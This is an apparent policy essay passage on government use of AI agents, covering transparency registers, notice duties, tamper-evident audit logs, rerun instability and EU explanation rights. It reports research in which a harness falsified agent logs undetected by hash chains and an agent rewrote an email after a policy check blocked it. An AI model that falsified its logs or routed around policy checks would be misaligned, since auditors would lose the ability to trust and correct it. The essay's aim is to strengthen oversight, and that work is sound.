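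Britain uses a standard template, the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, and publishes the completed records on the government's website. There were 59 records in May 2025, according to Data in government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025), and 125 by April 2026, according to *Designing transparency for government AI*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site. Tesseract Academy's *Algorithmic transparency corpus*, which is compiled outside government, had 136 records from 73 public bodies in August 2026.

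The number of records has therefore more than doubled, but this doesn't show what share of tools have one. Government Digital Service's *Working in the open* reports that by the end of 2025 departments had published records for every tool within the standard's scope that they had identified by March 2025. This leaves out tools that departments adopted later or failed to identify, as well as those used by arm's-length bodies, the semi-independent agencies that deliver many public services. The standard is now mandatory for these bodies too. The Government Digital Service has since evaluated whether the records increase public understanding and trust. Knowing whether anyone has used a record to dispute a decision would be at least as useful.

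### A duty to give notice without a right to receive it

Governments may find it easier to start with registers because an executive can order its own agencies to list their systems, while enforceable rights usually require legislation. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026) found this pattern in North Carolina. The researchers interviewed nine members of the state's AI Leadership Council and read 49 documents on AI governance, most from North Carolina and the rest from 18 other states.

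The state's Responsible Use Framework of August 2025 says that an agency "shall provide notice to those who may be impacted by its use" of AI. It also says that it creates no right enforceable against the state. If an agency fails to send the notice, officials higher up can insist on it, but the affected person can't rely on the framework to do so.

Like other applicants for public assistance, she can inspect the case file and appeal to a county hearing, then to a state hearing and then to a court. But without notice that AI was involved, neither she nor the hearing officer is likely to ask what part it played.

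In July 2026 the state published a roadmap recommending that benefits applicants be told, by March 2027, about the use of AI. The roadmap is advisory, and Gaikwad and colleagues found no statute, budget line or agency rule, in the provisions they examined, that would make this recommendation a right. A council member told them, "The strategic roadmap has recommendations, the budget has mandates." The researchers warn that inventories and a public plan could build trust before people have a binding way to challenge anything. They present this as a risk to test, and it is too early to say whether it has happened.

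A duty set by an executive document is also easy to withdraw. The US federal government has required agencies to list their uses of AI since December 2020. A 2024 memorandum added requirements to notify affected people and let them opt out. Its April 2025 replacement dropped both but kept the requirements for lists, human oversight and appeals. A person may therefore still be able to appeal a decision, but the memorandum no longer requires anyone to tell her that AI played a part in it.

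Article 26(11) of the EU's AI Act covers the high-risk systems that the Act lists by area of use, including essential public benefits, education and employment. A body that uses such a system to make decisions about people, or to assist in making them, must tell those people that they are subject to it. This duty therefore covers an agent that prepares a refusal for an official to approve, whereas the GDPR's specific duty to tell people about automated decisions applies only to those made solely by automated means.

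The duty still has gaps. Article 6(3) excludes some systems from the high-risk class if they perform only a narrow procedural or preparatory task and don't profile people, so a body might argue that a summariser needs no notice. Separate rules govern notice in law enforcement. Under the duty, a notice doesn't have to include a deadline, a contact or the name of whoever decides. One of the Act's recitals, which guide its interpretation but aren't binding on their own, says the notice should state the system's purpose and the type of decisions it makes, and mention the right to an explanation. A body could probably comply with two sentences in a form letter. The duty takes effect with the other postponed rules on 2 December 2027.

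### What people want the letter to tell them

In *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability*, Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) showed such a letter to 21 people in Europe and North America and interviewed them. The participants had rented out their homes for short stays, so they might plausibly receive one. The study used a system that Amsterdam had designed to estimate the likelihood that a reported home was an illegal holiday rental. Officials would then decide whether to investigate. The city had not put the system into use by January 2024, so the participants were reacting to an imagined accusation. All of them had at least a bachelor's degree, and people with less education might have found the material harder to use.

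The fictional letter warned the owner of a penalty of up to €21,750 and gave her a phone number and six weeks to object. It also mentioned that the city used AI in its investigations and referred her to the city's register with a case number. The letter explains well how to object and by when, and it connects the notice to the register. It is weaker on the agent's role, because the owner can't tell from the phrase "part of their workflow" what the system did with her address.

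Every participant wanted to know first why the system had flagged them. An information sheet based on the register entry gave an answer of sorts, a list of factors with scores, such as +3.87 for the street code and +2.5 for whether the person who reported the home was anonymous. Participants found it unhelpful. One wanted the city to "tell me the things I have actually missed". An owner can answer a claim that she had no licence by sending the licence, but there is nothing she can send in reply to a street code. (A later section deals with how to give reasons.)

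The other information participants wanted depended on how much they knew about AI. Those who knew little mostly had no interest in how the system worked, since they didn't see how knowing this would help them object. Those with moderate knowledge asked about the data, partly to check for bias or a breach of privacy. Participants who had worked on fairness in AI also wanted details of the model and its development. Some participants began to question the system itself when they imagined a situation in which they had never rented out the home, because this is hard to prove.

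The letter itself has to include whatever a person needs in order to object. A few participants admitted that they wouldn't have read the information sheet outside the interview, and some could raise concerns about the system only after reading it. It seems sensible to keep the letter short by putting the remaining technical detail behind a link. The link is more useful to a lawyer, an expert or a group of recipients. Participants thought that challenging the system, as opposed to their own warning, would be more feasible together with others.

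They also resented having to do this work. They thought citizens shouldn't be responsible for correcting an AI system's mistakes, and a few asked for compensation for the time they would lose to a false accusation. One wanted the city to talk to people before it sent a warning. This would take staff time in every case, even when the warning was justified, but it would catch some mistakes before anyone had to file an objection.

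### The case for keeping some of it secret

The British *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies* allows public bodies to omit information from a record if publishing it would endanger health and safety, prejudice law enforcement, harm someone's commercial interests or let people game a process.

The Department for Work and Pensions is testing a model to pick Universal Credit claims for review. It withholds some of the model's criteria because, it says, dishonest claimants who knew them could arrange their claims to avoid selection. Benefit overpayments came to £9.5 billion in 2024–25, or 3.3% of spending, according to WiredGov's *DWP warned over extensive new bank account check powers*, which carries a parliamentary committee's findings. The department credits its reviews with preventing £1.7 billion in incorrect payments, IBTimes UK reports.

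Critics at the Administrative Fairness Lab say that earlier tools at the department disproportionately flagged older people, disabled people and non-UK claimants. A model that learns from past cases could repeat this. They also object to the stress of reviews that find nothing wrong. Researchers and campaigners want claimants to be told more about why they were selected. Sarah Healey, the department's most senior official, says that the trial runs under existing safeguards and equality standards and that the department will consider alternatives if the model performs badly.

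The financial case for secrecy is weaker than it looks from these totals. The £9.5 billion includes error as well as fraud, and secrecy does nothing to reduce claimants' honest mistakes. The £1.7 billion is the saving from the whole review programme, so it doesn't show how much the model adds or how much the department would lose by being more open about it.

Still, the worry about gaming is reasonable for some criteria. If a model flags claims that come with a landlord's letter but no phone number, a fraudster who learns this will add a number. Learning that the model uses age wouldn't help him, because he can't change his age, though he might lie about it where nobody checks. The department could therefore name the types of data that the model uses and withhold the exact signals and thresholds. An organised group could still compare many notices and work out part of the pattern.

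A model can also be checked for discrimination while its criteria stay secret. An independent examiner could inspect it in confidence and publish how often it selects disabled claimants for review and how often those reviews find an error, compared with other claimants. A fraudster couldn't learn from those figures how to avoid a review. Australia's royal commission on Robodebt, a scheme that wrongly calculated welfare debts, went further and recommended making business rules and algorithms available to independent experts.

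The argument also weakens as a case proceeds. Once the department proposes to cut a payment, the claimant mainly needs the evidence against her, such as a bank statement that shows undeclared savings. The department can give her this without revealing why the model picked her claim.

Trade secrets are a weaker reason for withholding a notice. The allowance agency can tell an applicant that its agent counted €2,060 from her payslip without revealing anything about how the vendor built the agent. A vendor may have a better claim to keep its code and the model's settings out of a public register, although an examiner might still need to see them.

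Secrecy is hardest to justify towards people whose reviews find nothing wrong. They have no adverse decision to appeal, so a model could select the same disabled claimant every year without any tribunal hearing of it. The department could at least tell each of them that a model selected their claim, what types of data it used and where to complain if they keep being selected.

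## Keeping a record from which the decision can be reconstructed

Suppose the applicant objects to the refusal and an official reopens her file. If the file holds only the letter and the figure of €2,060, the official can't tell whether the agent misread the payslip, applied an old rule or lost track of the back payment. Each mistake would need a different correction. To identify the mistake, he needs the audit trail, which the agency has to store while the agent works because nobody can reliably recreate it afterwards.

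### What the agency has to store

*A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) proposes that the record for any agent cover at least its starting and stopping, its actions, its decisions and referrals to people, and what those people did. It also proposes keeping the agent's goals, permissions and configuration on file from the start. The proposal is untested but is a reasonable starting point. A public body should add the legal rule in force and the time an official spent on the case.

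For the invented refusal, the trail might look like this:

| Time | Event | Contents of the entry | Writer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 09:14:00 | Start | Versions of the agent, model and instructions; the agent's permissions | Agency's server |
| 09:14:01 | Rule lookup | Text in force on 7 April: limit €1,900, one-off back payments don't count | Rules database |
| 09:14:03 | Document access | Payslip of 31 March | Document store |
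| 09:14:06 | Tool call by the sub-agent that reads payslips | Result: basic pay €1,880, back payment €180, total €2,060 | Agent |
| 09:14:07 | Hand-off to the main agent | "Monthly income: €2,060" | Agent |
| 09:14:08 | Tool call by the main agent | Compares 2,060 with 1,900. Result: over the limit | Agent |
| 09:14:15 | Draft | Full text of the refusal | Agent |
| 11:02:10 to 11:02:31 | Official's review | Opens the draft but not the payslip; approves after 21 seconds | Case system |
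| 11:02:40 | Dispatch | Copy of the letter, recipient's address | Mail server |

The mistake is visible in the hand-off at 09:14:07. The sub-agent had read both amounts and their labels correctly but passed on only the total, so the main agent could not identify €180 of it as a back payment. The agency can now instruct the sub-agent to pass on every line of the payslip, and it can also search other files for the same kind of hand-off.

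An entry containing only "payslip read" would have left all this out. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between a log that lists an action and one that holds enough detail to reconstruct it. The paper also shows that a single missing field can make it impossible to check whether a rule was followed, however many other events the log contains. If the allowance agency didn't record which version of the rule it used, nobody could tell from the log whether it had applied the law in force on 7 April.

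The log should also include failed attempts. In an example from Nian and colleagues, a policy check blocks an agent's e-mail, the agent rewrites it, and a person approves the second version. If the log contains only the final e-mail, an auditor can't tell whether the agent followed the policy or found a way around it. The log should also mark the start and end of each stage. Otherwise, a missing approval could mean that nobody gave approval or that the software failed to record it.

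### What a hash chain proves

A log that the agency can quietly edit is weak evidence in a dispute with the agency. The usual protection is a hash chain. A hash function turns any text into a short string, a kind of fingerprint, and changing even one character of the text produces a different string. In *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for controlling what agents may do, each log entry stores its number, the previous entry's hash and its own hash:

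hash of entry n = H(hash of entry n−1, n, contents of entry n)

Here H is SHA-256, a standard hash function. If someone later changes the eighth entry to claim that the official opened the payslip, the entry will no longer match its hash. If they replace that hash too, the ninth entry will no longer match its own, because the ninth hash was calculated from the old eighth one. They would have to recalculate every later hash as well.

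Someone with full access to the log could rewrite the chain so that it still looks valid. The agency should therefore regularly deposit the latest hash with someone outside its control, such as an audit office, so that a rewritten chain won't match the deposited hash. Without such an outside check, people still have to trust whoever runs the log, as *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out. The protection adds little delay. Nian and colleagues measured a median of 8.3 milliseconds for checking actions before they ran and keeping tamper-evident records of them.

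A hash chain can't show that an entry was true when the software wrote it, or that the software recorded everything. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which describes a system that uses a hash chain, explicitly excludes completeness from its goals.

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this limit on coding agents. They added a hash chain to the log of one agent's harness, the software that calls the agent's tools and records what happened. They then made the harness falsify the log, leaving out a reply from the model in 14 runs and inserting a sentence the model had never produced in another 14, and the chain verified in all 28.

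Logs can also be misleading without sabotage. In 19 of 28 runs in one set, a widely used harness refused some of the model's requests and recorded neither the requests nor the refusals. Dai and colleagues found that only 33 of the 365 logs they hadn't altered were misleading, nearly all of them from that harness, but nothing in those logs showed that anything was missing.

Human readers who studied the logs carefully and decided by majority identified 37% of the altered logs and wrongly suspected 10% of the clean ones. Comparing the log with a second account kept outside the harness worked much better. In one test, it caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean logs. None of the 16 agent frameworks the researchers examined keeps a record that outsiders can check without trusting the software that wrote it.

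A benefits agency is better placed than users of those frameworks because its document store, case system and mail server already keep records that the agent doesn't control. In the table, only the four entries from the first tool call to the draft depend on the agent's own reporting. The agency could check those too by having a separate program record everything that passes between the agent and the model.

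Separate records also let an auditor test what the agency tells the public. In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue that a claim such as "an official approves every refusal" is too vague to check. They say a claim has to specify the policy, the actions and period it covers, the records that would settle it, who writes those records, and a rule for reaching a verdict. The agency could instead claim that every refusal letter it sent in April followed an official's approval of that exact letter. An auditor would then compare the mail server's list of sent letters with the approvals in the case system.

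A single letter without an approval disproves the claim that every letter was approved, as long as the list of approvals is complete. Proving the claim takes more work, because the auditor has to match every letter to an approval and make sure that none could have bypassed the mail server. If the agency has lost a day's approvals, the auditor can't tell whether that day's letters were approved. Zhao and colleagues developed the method on invented records and haven't tested it, although it borrows from established auditing practice.

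The researchers leave open who should bear the uncertainty when a record is incomplete. When an agency refuses someone an allowance, the agency should bear it, because it controls the record. If it can't show how it reached the refusal, it should decide the claim again rather than expect the applicant to prove what went wrong.

### Why running the agent again may give another answer

An agency with a poor record might run the agent again to see what it does. Even with the same model and payslip, the second run may end differently, because language models usually choose each word partly at random. A setting called temperature controls this randomness, but some variation remains even at zero. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, suggest several causes, though they can't confirm them for commercial models. Computers round numbers as they add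 them, so adding them in a different order can give a slightly different total. The order may depend on which servers handle the request and how busy they are. If two words are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one the model chooses, and that can change the rest of the answer. A database the agent uses may also have changed since the first run.

Repeated runs can at least show how far an outcome depends on chance. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme define stability as the share of runs that give the most common answer, so 14 out of 20 is 70%. They asked three models from 2024 to decide 500 disputes from US appeals on which the judges had disagreed, running each dispute 20 times with temperature at zero. Claude 3.5 gave conflicting answers to 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o to 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 to 50.4%. A legal expert who read pairs of conflicting answers found no unsound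 analysis. The answers differed only in the weight they gave to the arguments, so a judge who read just one would have no reason to suspect that chance had played a part.

These were unusually hard questions. Newer models have been more consistent on other legal tasks, although the tests were small. In *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026), two systems, one of them Gemini 3.5 Flash, changed between 4 and 9 of 90 labels when they analysed the same contracts again. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three models each scored 15 items from Thai bar-exam essays three times. The models' agreement with their own scores across the three attempts was 0.998, 0.945 and 0.877, where 1 is perfect.

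A test closer to public administration produced much worse results. In *Street-Level AI*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2025) had models rank households in St. Louis by how urgently they needed housing help. Two rankings by the same model correlated at only 0.03 to 0.48, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. But the researchers used small models, run locally to protect the households' data. The ranking method also compares randomly selected pairs of households, which may explain some of the difference between the rankings. Larger models were mostly consistent when they chose between the same two households ten times.

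An agency has to test its agent's stability on its own cases, because it can't assume that a newer or larger model will be stable or that fixing the version will make it so. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) measured how often models with fixed versions changed their verdicts on other models' answers. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed at most 0.24% of its verdicts, while the larger Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed between 5% and 10%.

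For a disputed case, it could run the agent 20 times on the stored file, with the original documents, tool results and versions. If 13 runs exclude the back payment and seven count it, the refusal depended partly on chance and an official should decide. If all 20 count it, the agent is consistent but wrong. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* also found such persistent errors, so it reports consistency and correctness separately.

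Twenty identical results don't rule out chance either, because an agent that gives a different answer 14% of the time would still pass a 20-run test about once in 20 attempts. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), another study of models judging text, a majority vote needed 11 runs on average to have a 95% chance of matching the verdict from 50 runs. Voting can reduce the influence of chance, but it won't correct an error that most of the runs share.

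Rerunning an agent on an identical application also doesn't show whether the applicant's writing style affects the decision. In *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, Priest (2026) had models rewrite US consumer complaints in the styles of people of different ages, education and social position, and told them to keep every fact. Two versions of the same complaint led to different decisions about paying the customer 2.6% to 6.3% of the time. Some rewrites changed a relevant fact, but decisions still differed among those in which two independent models found no such change. An agency could test for this before it deploys an agent by submitting reworded copies of old claims.

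### Identifying the agent and proving its authority

The trail must also show who acted. If the agent works through an official's account, the case system attributes the agent's steps to that official, so an automatic approval can look like a human one. Each agent and sub-agent therefore needs its own identifier, with a record of who or what started it. Otherwise, as Nian and colleagues note, a log may show which agent made a call but not which agent delegated the task.

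An identifier still doesn't prove permission. Many online services manage permission with a standard called OAuth, in which a separate server issues a grant that states what a program may do. In September 2026 a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, published a draft that applies this approach to agents. According to Zhao and colleagues, a click on "confirm" in the agent's own interface counts as authorisation under the draft only if it is tied to such a grant. An official's approval of a refusal letter should include the letter's hash, so that the agent can't change the text afterwards.

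The draft's minimum list of log fields is less strict. It includes the action the agent requested but not details such as the recipient. Other standards are unfinished too. A July 2026 draft on documentation from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) covers datasets and models but leaves whole systems for later, so it defines no field for an approval step. An international standard on AI logging, ISO/IEC 24970, had reached its final draft by September, and a European one was awaiting approval. For now, agencies have to specify in their contracts what they need.

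Applicants are starting to use agents as well. Amy Gleason, who heads the U.S. DOGE Service, said in November 2026 that she had used one to pursue a tax refund from the District of Columbia. It found that the city was waiting for a utility bill, obtained the bill, uploaded it and followed up by phone, MeriTalk reports. Gleason didn't yet know whether the refund would arrive. She asked how people could limit what an agent may do, withdraw its access and track the agents they have authorised. An agent that uses someone's login can do anything that person can do on the site.

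Shared logins also make the record less reliable. If the applicant's agent wrongly tells the allowance agency that the back payment is regular income, the record will show this as her own statement. A separate authorization could let the agent upload documents but not make declarations or withdraw a claim. The log would then show whether she or the agent had acted, and whether the agent had stayed within its permissions.

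### How long to keep the record

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout their lifetime. Zhao and colleagues point out that the article doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim. In the Act as adopted in 2024, Articles 19 and 26 require both the provider and the body using the system to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. These duties take effect in December 2027, along with the other high-risk rules.

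Six months may not be enough for an appeal that goes to court. The agency should keep the full record at least until the deadline for objecting has passed and any appeal is over. Keeping it longer would help the agency find other people affected by the same mistake.

But a full record contains payslips, addresses and perhaps medical letters, and the GDPR doesn't allow an agency to keep personal data longer than necessary. The record also shows how many seconds each official spent on each case, so staff have an interest in limiting access too. A hash chain makes deletion harder because removing an entry breaks the chain. *aiAuthZ* addresses this by encrypting the sensitive content and calculating the chain from a fingerprint of it. The agency can later destroy the content without breaking the chain, and the deletion is recorded as a new entry.

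This compromise leaves the applicant with less evidence after the deletion, because the log still proves that the agency refused her claim but no longer contains the €180. The agency should tell her the deletion date in the refusal letter, so that she knows how long she has to ask for a copy. Someone might also be able to recover a deleted income figure from the fingerprint by calculating the hash of every plausible income and checking which one matches. The agency could prevent this by adding a long random number to the content before hashing it, and deleting that number along with the content.

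*Agent Flight Recorder* encrypts entries so that the operator can disclose them one at a time. The agency could give the applicant the entries about her payslip without exposing anyone else's data.

### When the software has no place for a reason

Even an accurate and complete log contains only what the software allows people or agents to enter. Disability examiners for the US Social Security Administration must use the Electronic Claims Analysis Tool (eCAT) for initial decisions. This conventional software takes them through five steps set by regulation and uses their answers to produce a standard explanation, which administrative law judges and federal courts see if the claimant appeals.

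*When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules* (Talbert, 2026) argues that this design can remove legitimate lines of reasoning from the record. If the screens offer no way to record an argument, the argument doesn't appear in the explanation, and the court has no reason to ask why the examiner didn't consider it.

In version 9.0 of eCAT, the agency stopped examiners from using one vocational rule to determine the outcome by changing the software rather than the regulation. According to Talbert, the aim was to prevent inadvertent use of the rule, so the change may only have stopped a legal error. The essay doesn't show that any claimant lost benefits because of it. The effect is clearer in the essay's other example, in which US Immigration and Customs Enforcement removed "release" from the recommendations its risk-assessment tool could make about detainees. One study estimated that this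 halved releases.

An AI agent's instructions and forms can restrict a decision in the same way. If the allowance form has a field for monthly income but none for excluded payments, neither the agent nor the official can record that the €180 doesn't count. A judge will then see only "income: €2,060", even if every entry is accurate and the hash chain is intact. The trail should include the version of the form and the options it offered. A free-text field for anything the form doesn't cover would also help.

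Talbert wants agencies to disclose design features that limit how officials can reason. Before making a change that substantially alters the reasoning available to officials or the outcomes, an agency should consider whether the law requires public notice and comment. Small changes to the interface wouldn't count as substantial.

### The case for a new kind of record

In *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, Caputo (2026) argues that a language model's reasons exist, if anywhere, in patterns of internal activity that people can't yet interpret, and that its written explanations may not reflect them. US courts review an agency's decision using an administrative record of the information the agency considered and the reasons it gave. Caputo argues that if a model's reasons aren't readable, agencies need to supplement that record with evidence about the system.

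He calls this supplement a Model and System Dossier. It would describe the system's role and data, how well it performs for different groups, how the agency tested it for failures and monitors it, and who is responsible. It would also list every change to the system and any information the vendor keeps secret. The amount of detail would depend on what is at stake, so a program that sorts mail would need much less than one that recommends refusing disability benefits.

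If an update significantly changes outcomes, the factors behind them or the groups affected, the agency would have to revise the dossier, give notice and explain the expected effect. If the update changes the standard the agency applies in practice, Caputo would treat it as an amendment to the rule, with the usual public procedure. The same principle could cover a configuration change like the one in eCAT, even though eCAT isn't a language model.

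The allowance case suggests that Caputo's argument applies more to some tasks than others. The mistake could be found from the trail, without looking inside the model, because the agent worked in small, separate steps. An agency can make more of its decisions traceable by dividing the work this way and leaving the arithmetic to ordinary code. The argument is stronger for a hardship waiver, where one call to a model might weigh illness, debt and family circumstances together. Caputo accepts that human officials' reasoning is also hard to inspect.

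The most disputable part of Caputo's proposal is "deference to audit". Courts would presume that the technical side of an agency's decision was reasonable if the agency had met defined standards for documentation, testing and independent verification. Challengers could still win by pointing to specific flaws. Caputo acknowledges that internal auditors may lack independence and that outside government auditors would need more technical capacity.

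This could give agencies a good reason to test their systems properly. But an agent that handles 98% of claims correctly might pass its audit, and the applicant with the back payment would still be among the other 2%. She would probably need an expert to find a flaw in the dossier, whereas she could see the mistake herself in the hand-off entry in her file. Courts could reasonably presume that an audited system is sound in general, but they shouldn't presume that it got the facts of her case right.

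## Explaining a decision so that it can be challenged

The audit trail shows where the allowance agent went wrong, but the applicant normally gets only a letter. The agency can use it to explain why the law requires a refusal, what its software did with her payslip, or what would have had to be different for her to qualify. People call all three "explanations", but an accurate explanation of one kind may leave out what she needs to find the mistake.

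### Three explanations of one refusal

For the invented refusal, the three might read like this:

- A legal justification gives the rule and the facts to which the agency applied it: "The allowance is for people with a countable income of up to €1,900 a month. One-off back payments don't count. We counted €2,060 from your payslip of 31 March, so we have refused your claim."
- A causal account describes what the system did: "One program found basic pay of €1,880 and a back payment of €180 on your payslip. It passed only the total to a second program, which compared €2,060 with the limit and drafted this letter. An official approved the draft in 21 seconds."
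- A counterfactual explanation describes what would have changed the outcome: "You would have received the allowance if your monthly income had been €160 lower."

The legal justification lets her find the error. Her payslip lists €1,880 and a back payment of €180, so she can see that the agency reached €2,060 by counting the back payment, which its own letter rules out. She can find the error only because the letter includes the figure, the document it came from and the exclusion.

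The causal account contains both amounts but not the rule that excludes one of them, so an applicant who doesn't know the rule would learn how the software worked but not that it had made a mistake. The account is more useful to the agency, which has to find other claims that went through the same hand-off, and to a lawyer who wants to know why the official didn't open the payslip.

The counterfactual is the shortest explanation and the most harmful one here. It describes the agent's calculation correctly, but the applicant might respond by working fewer hours, giving up €160 a month in wages to qualify for an allowance she was already entitled to. Another counterfactual is just as true: "You would have received the allowance if we had not counted the €180." That one reveals the mistake at once, but the agency would probably write it only if it already suspected that the back payment was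 the problem.

*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* explains why this happens. Researchers have developed counterfactuals mostly for recourse, which means helping someone get a better result next time. Recourse presupposes that the decision was correct, but a person contesting a decision assumes it was wrong. The paper concludes that counterfactuals are an inefficient way for that person to detect errors in data or computation.

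Counterfactuals are better at exposing discrimination. "You would have been offered an interview if you had been white" is strong evidence, and a layperson can understand it. But a rejected applicant may need to see many such statements. A black woman might still have been rejected if she had been a white woman or a black man, but offered an interview if she had been a white man. The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of characteristics, and an employer that chooses which counterfactuals to disclose can pick harmless ones. The paper therefore proposes letting people test a limited number of their own counterfactuals on the model. The allowance applicant could enter €1,880 and see the refusal change to a grant.

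### What the EU Court requires

The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in a solely automated decision, but only a recital mentions an explanation of the decision itself. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recounts how scholars disagreed for years about whether the regulation created a right to an explanation. The EU Court of Justice largely settled the question on 27 February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*.

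The case began when an Austrian mobile operator refused a customer, known in the court papers as CK, a phone contract worth €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated her creditworthiness as too low. She asked how the agency had reached this result. An Austrian court found that the agency hadn't told her enough, and a court in Vienna then asked the EU Court what information would have been enough.

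*The Hollow Explanation* (SmarterArticles, 2026), a blog essay on the case and its aftermath, quotes the Court's answer that a company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" clearly enough for the person to know what information about her was used in the decision and how. According to the Court's press release, the explanation must enable her to understand and challenge the decision.

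Neither handing over the algorithm nor describing every step of the computation meets this standard. The GDPR also requires information to be concise, intelligible and in plain language, and a formula is none of these to most people. If the allowance agency sent the applicant all of its agent's instructions and code, she would be no closer to the €180.

The Court suggested that it could be appropriate to tell someone how far a change in her data would have altered the result. The agency would also have to tell the applicant which data it had used and how, so its letter would have to include the €2,060 and the payslip. The unhelpful letter about earning €160 less would not be enough, although the Court's suggestion alone seems to permit it.

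Companies can no longer refuse an explanation just by calling the information a trade secret. They have to give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. National law can't impose a general ban on access to trade secrets either. In the United States, by contrast, the Wisconsin Supreme Court accepted in 2016 that a defendant couldn't inspect COMPAS, a proprietary program that predicts reoffending, because the judge had given separate reasons for the sentence.

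The EU judgment does not settle how much detail people will get after this weighing. According to Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*, earlier courts generally let companies disclose the types of data and the main factors while keeping source code and exact settings secret, so that nobody could recalculate a score. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal required a company to disclose the weights it used across all cases, but not what had counted in the individual case. The allowance applicant would learn from such a disclosure that income matters a great deal, which she already knew.

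A public body that buys its agent from a vendor should make sure its contract lets it pass the vendor's information to an authority or court. Otherwise, it may be unable to follow the procedure the Court laid down.

The right is also limited to solely automated decisions. If an official approves each refusal, the agency may argue that the right doesn't apply. After the *SCHUFA* ruling, this argument fails if the official draws strongly on the agent's output.

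### What Article 86 of the AI Act adds

Article 86 of the AI Act applies when a body decides "on the basis of the output" of a high-risk system. The decision doesn't have to be solely automated, so the article can cover a refusal that an agent prepared and an official approved. The affected person can ask the body for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. For the allowance, the agency would tell the person that an agent had read the payslip and that the agency had counted €2,060.

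The right applies only to systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses, and it excludes those used in critical infrastructure. The decision must have a legal or similarly significant effect, and the person must believe that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. Other EU or national law can restrict the right. Article 86 also applies only to the extent that other EU law doesn't already provide the same right, so a person refused by an agent acting alone would probably have to rely on the GDPR. The body has to explain only to people who ask, so someone who was never told about the agent is unlikely to use the right.

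It is unclear whether people can already rely on Article 86. The Act as adopted in 2024 set 2 August 2026 as its general starting date, and the article is outside the chapter on high-risk systems, whose duties don't apply until December 2027. But that chapter also contains the rules on which systems count as high-risk, and until those rules apply, a body could argue that nobody has the right yet. An agency should still answer such requests, since it will need a procedure for them by the end of 2027.

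Lenders face a stricter rule sooner, under the EU's new Consumer Credit Directive, which applies from 20 November 2026. Whenever automated processing was "involved" in assessing a consumer's creditworthiness, she can request an explanation and ask the lender to review the decision. An applicant for a public allowance has no equally simple rule to rely on, even though she may depend more on the outcome than someone buying furniture on credit.

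### The charge that explanations have become a fiction

Górski argues that much of what companies offer under these rights is a "regulatory fiction", because it complies with the rules on paper but doesn't help the person. In his view, methods for explaining AI were made to help developers find faults in a model. A bank that passes the output to a customer gives her weights and percentages that she can't connect to her own situation.

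He would replace technical explanations with a justification that sets out the facts, the legal and contractual rules, and an argument that connects them. He compares this to how people expect a judge to give reasons based on the law, rather than explain which neurons fired while deciding.

Górski's evidence doesn't fully support his conclusion. Some of it comes from his earlier studies, in which lawyers saw texts marked to show which passages had most influenced an AI classifier, and weren't sure how to interpret them. The studies he describes tested lawyers, not people whom a bank had turned down. But the homeowners in the Amsterdam study had much the same difficulty, as they couldn't make use of a score of +3.87 for a street code.

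Other researchers see the problem in the law or in the research meant to serve it. SmarterArticles reports that a systematic review by Benjamin Fresz, Elena Dubovitskaya and Marco Huber found that most academic work meant to connect law and explainable AI fails to do so. Hummel and Stenberg (2025), in *The Bidirectional Relationship Between XAI and Regulation*, observe that the AI Act mainly regulates the relationship between the companies that provide systems and the organisations that use them, with too little attention to end users. *An Uninterpretable Right* goes furthest, arguing that legal and machine reasoning are so different that a right to an explanation both reassures and misleads people.

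*Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (2026) ranks explanation methods by how well their properties match the Act's requirements. It leaves out how an organisation should present the results to the people who receive them, which is a reasonable limit for a study. But an agency that chose its method from such a ranking could have good grounds for claiming compliance and still not know whether any applicant understood the letter explaining its decision.

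The objection in *An Uninterpretable Right* goes too far in the case of the allowance. The allowance rule is simple arithmetic, so a letter with the right three facts lets the applicant find the mistake even if no one understands the model. The objection is stronger where a model predicts something, such as whether a borrower will repay or whether a claimant has committed fraud, because there may be no rule the person could check the result against.

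### What attribution methods can't show

To explain predictions, organisations often use attribution methods, which estimate how much each input contributed to a result. Such a method might attribute 40% of a refusal to the applicant's age. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) prove in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* that LIME, a popular attribution method, can't establish that a particular decision was wrong. They prove the same for counterfactual explanations and for a method called Anchors.

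In their setup, a bank wants to know whether someone will repay. It approves her if the probability is above a threshold τ that reflects how much risk it accepts:

correct decision: approve if p(x) > τ

actual decision: approve if p̂(x̃) > τ

Here x is her true characteristics, and p(x) is the true probability that someone with those characteristics repays. The bank knows neither for certain, so it uses the data in its files, x̃, and a model's estimate, p̂. The decision is wrong by the bank's own standard if the two lines give different answers, which can happen because the model estimates badly or the file contains false data.

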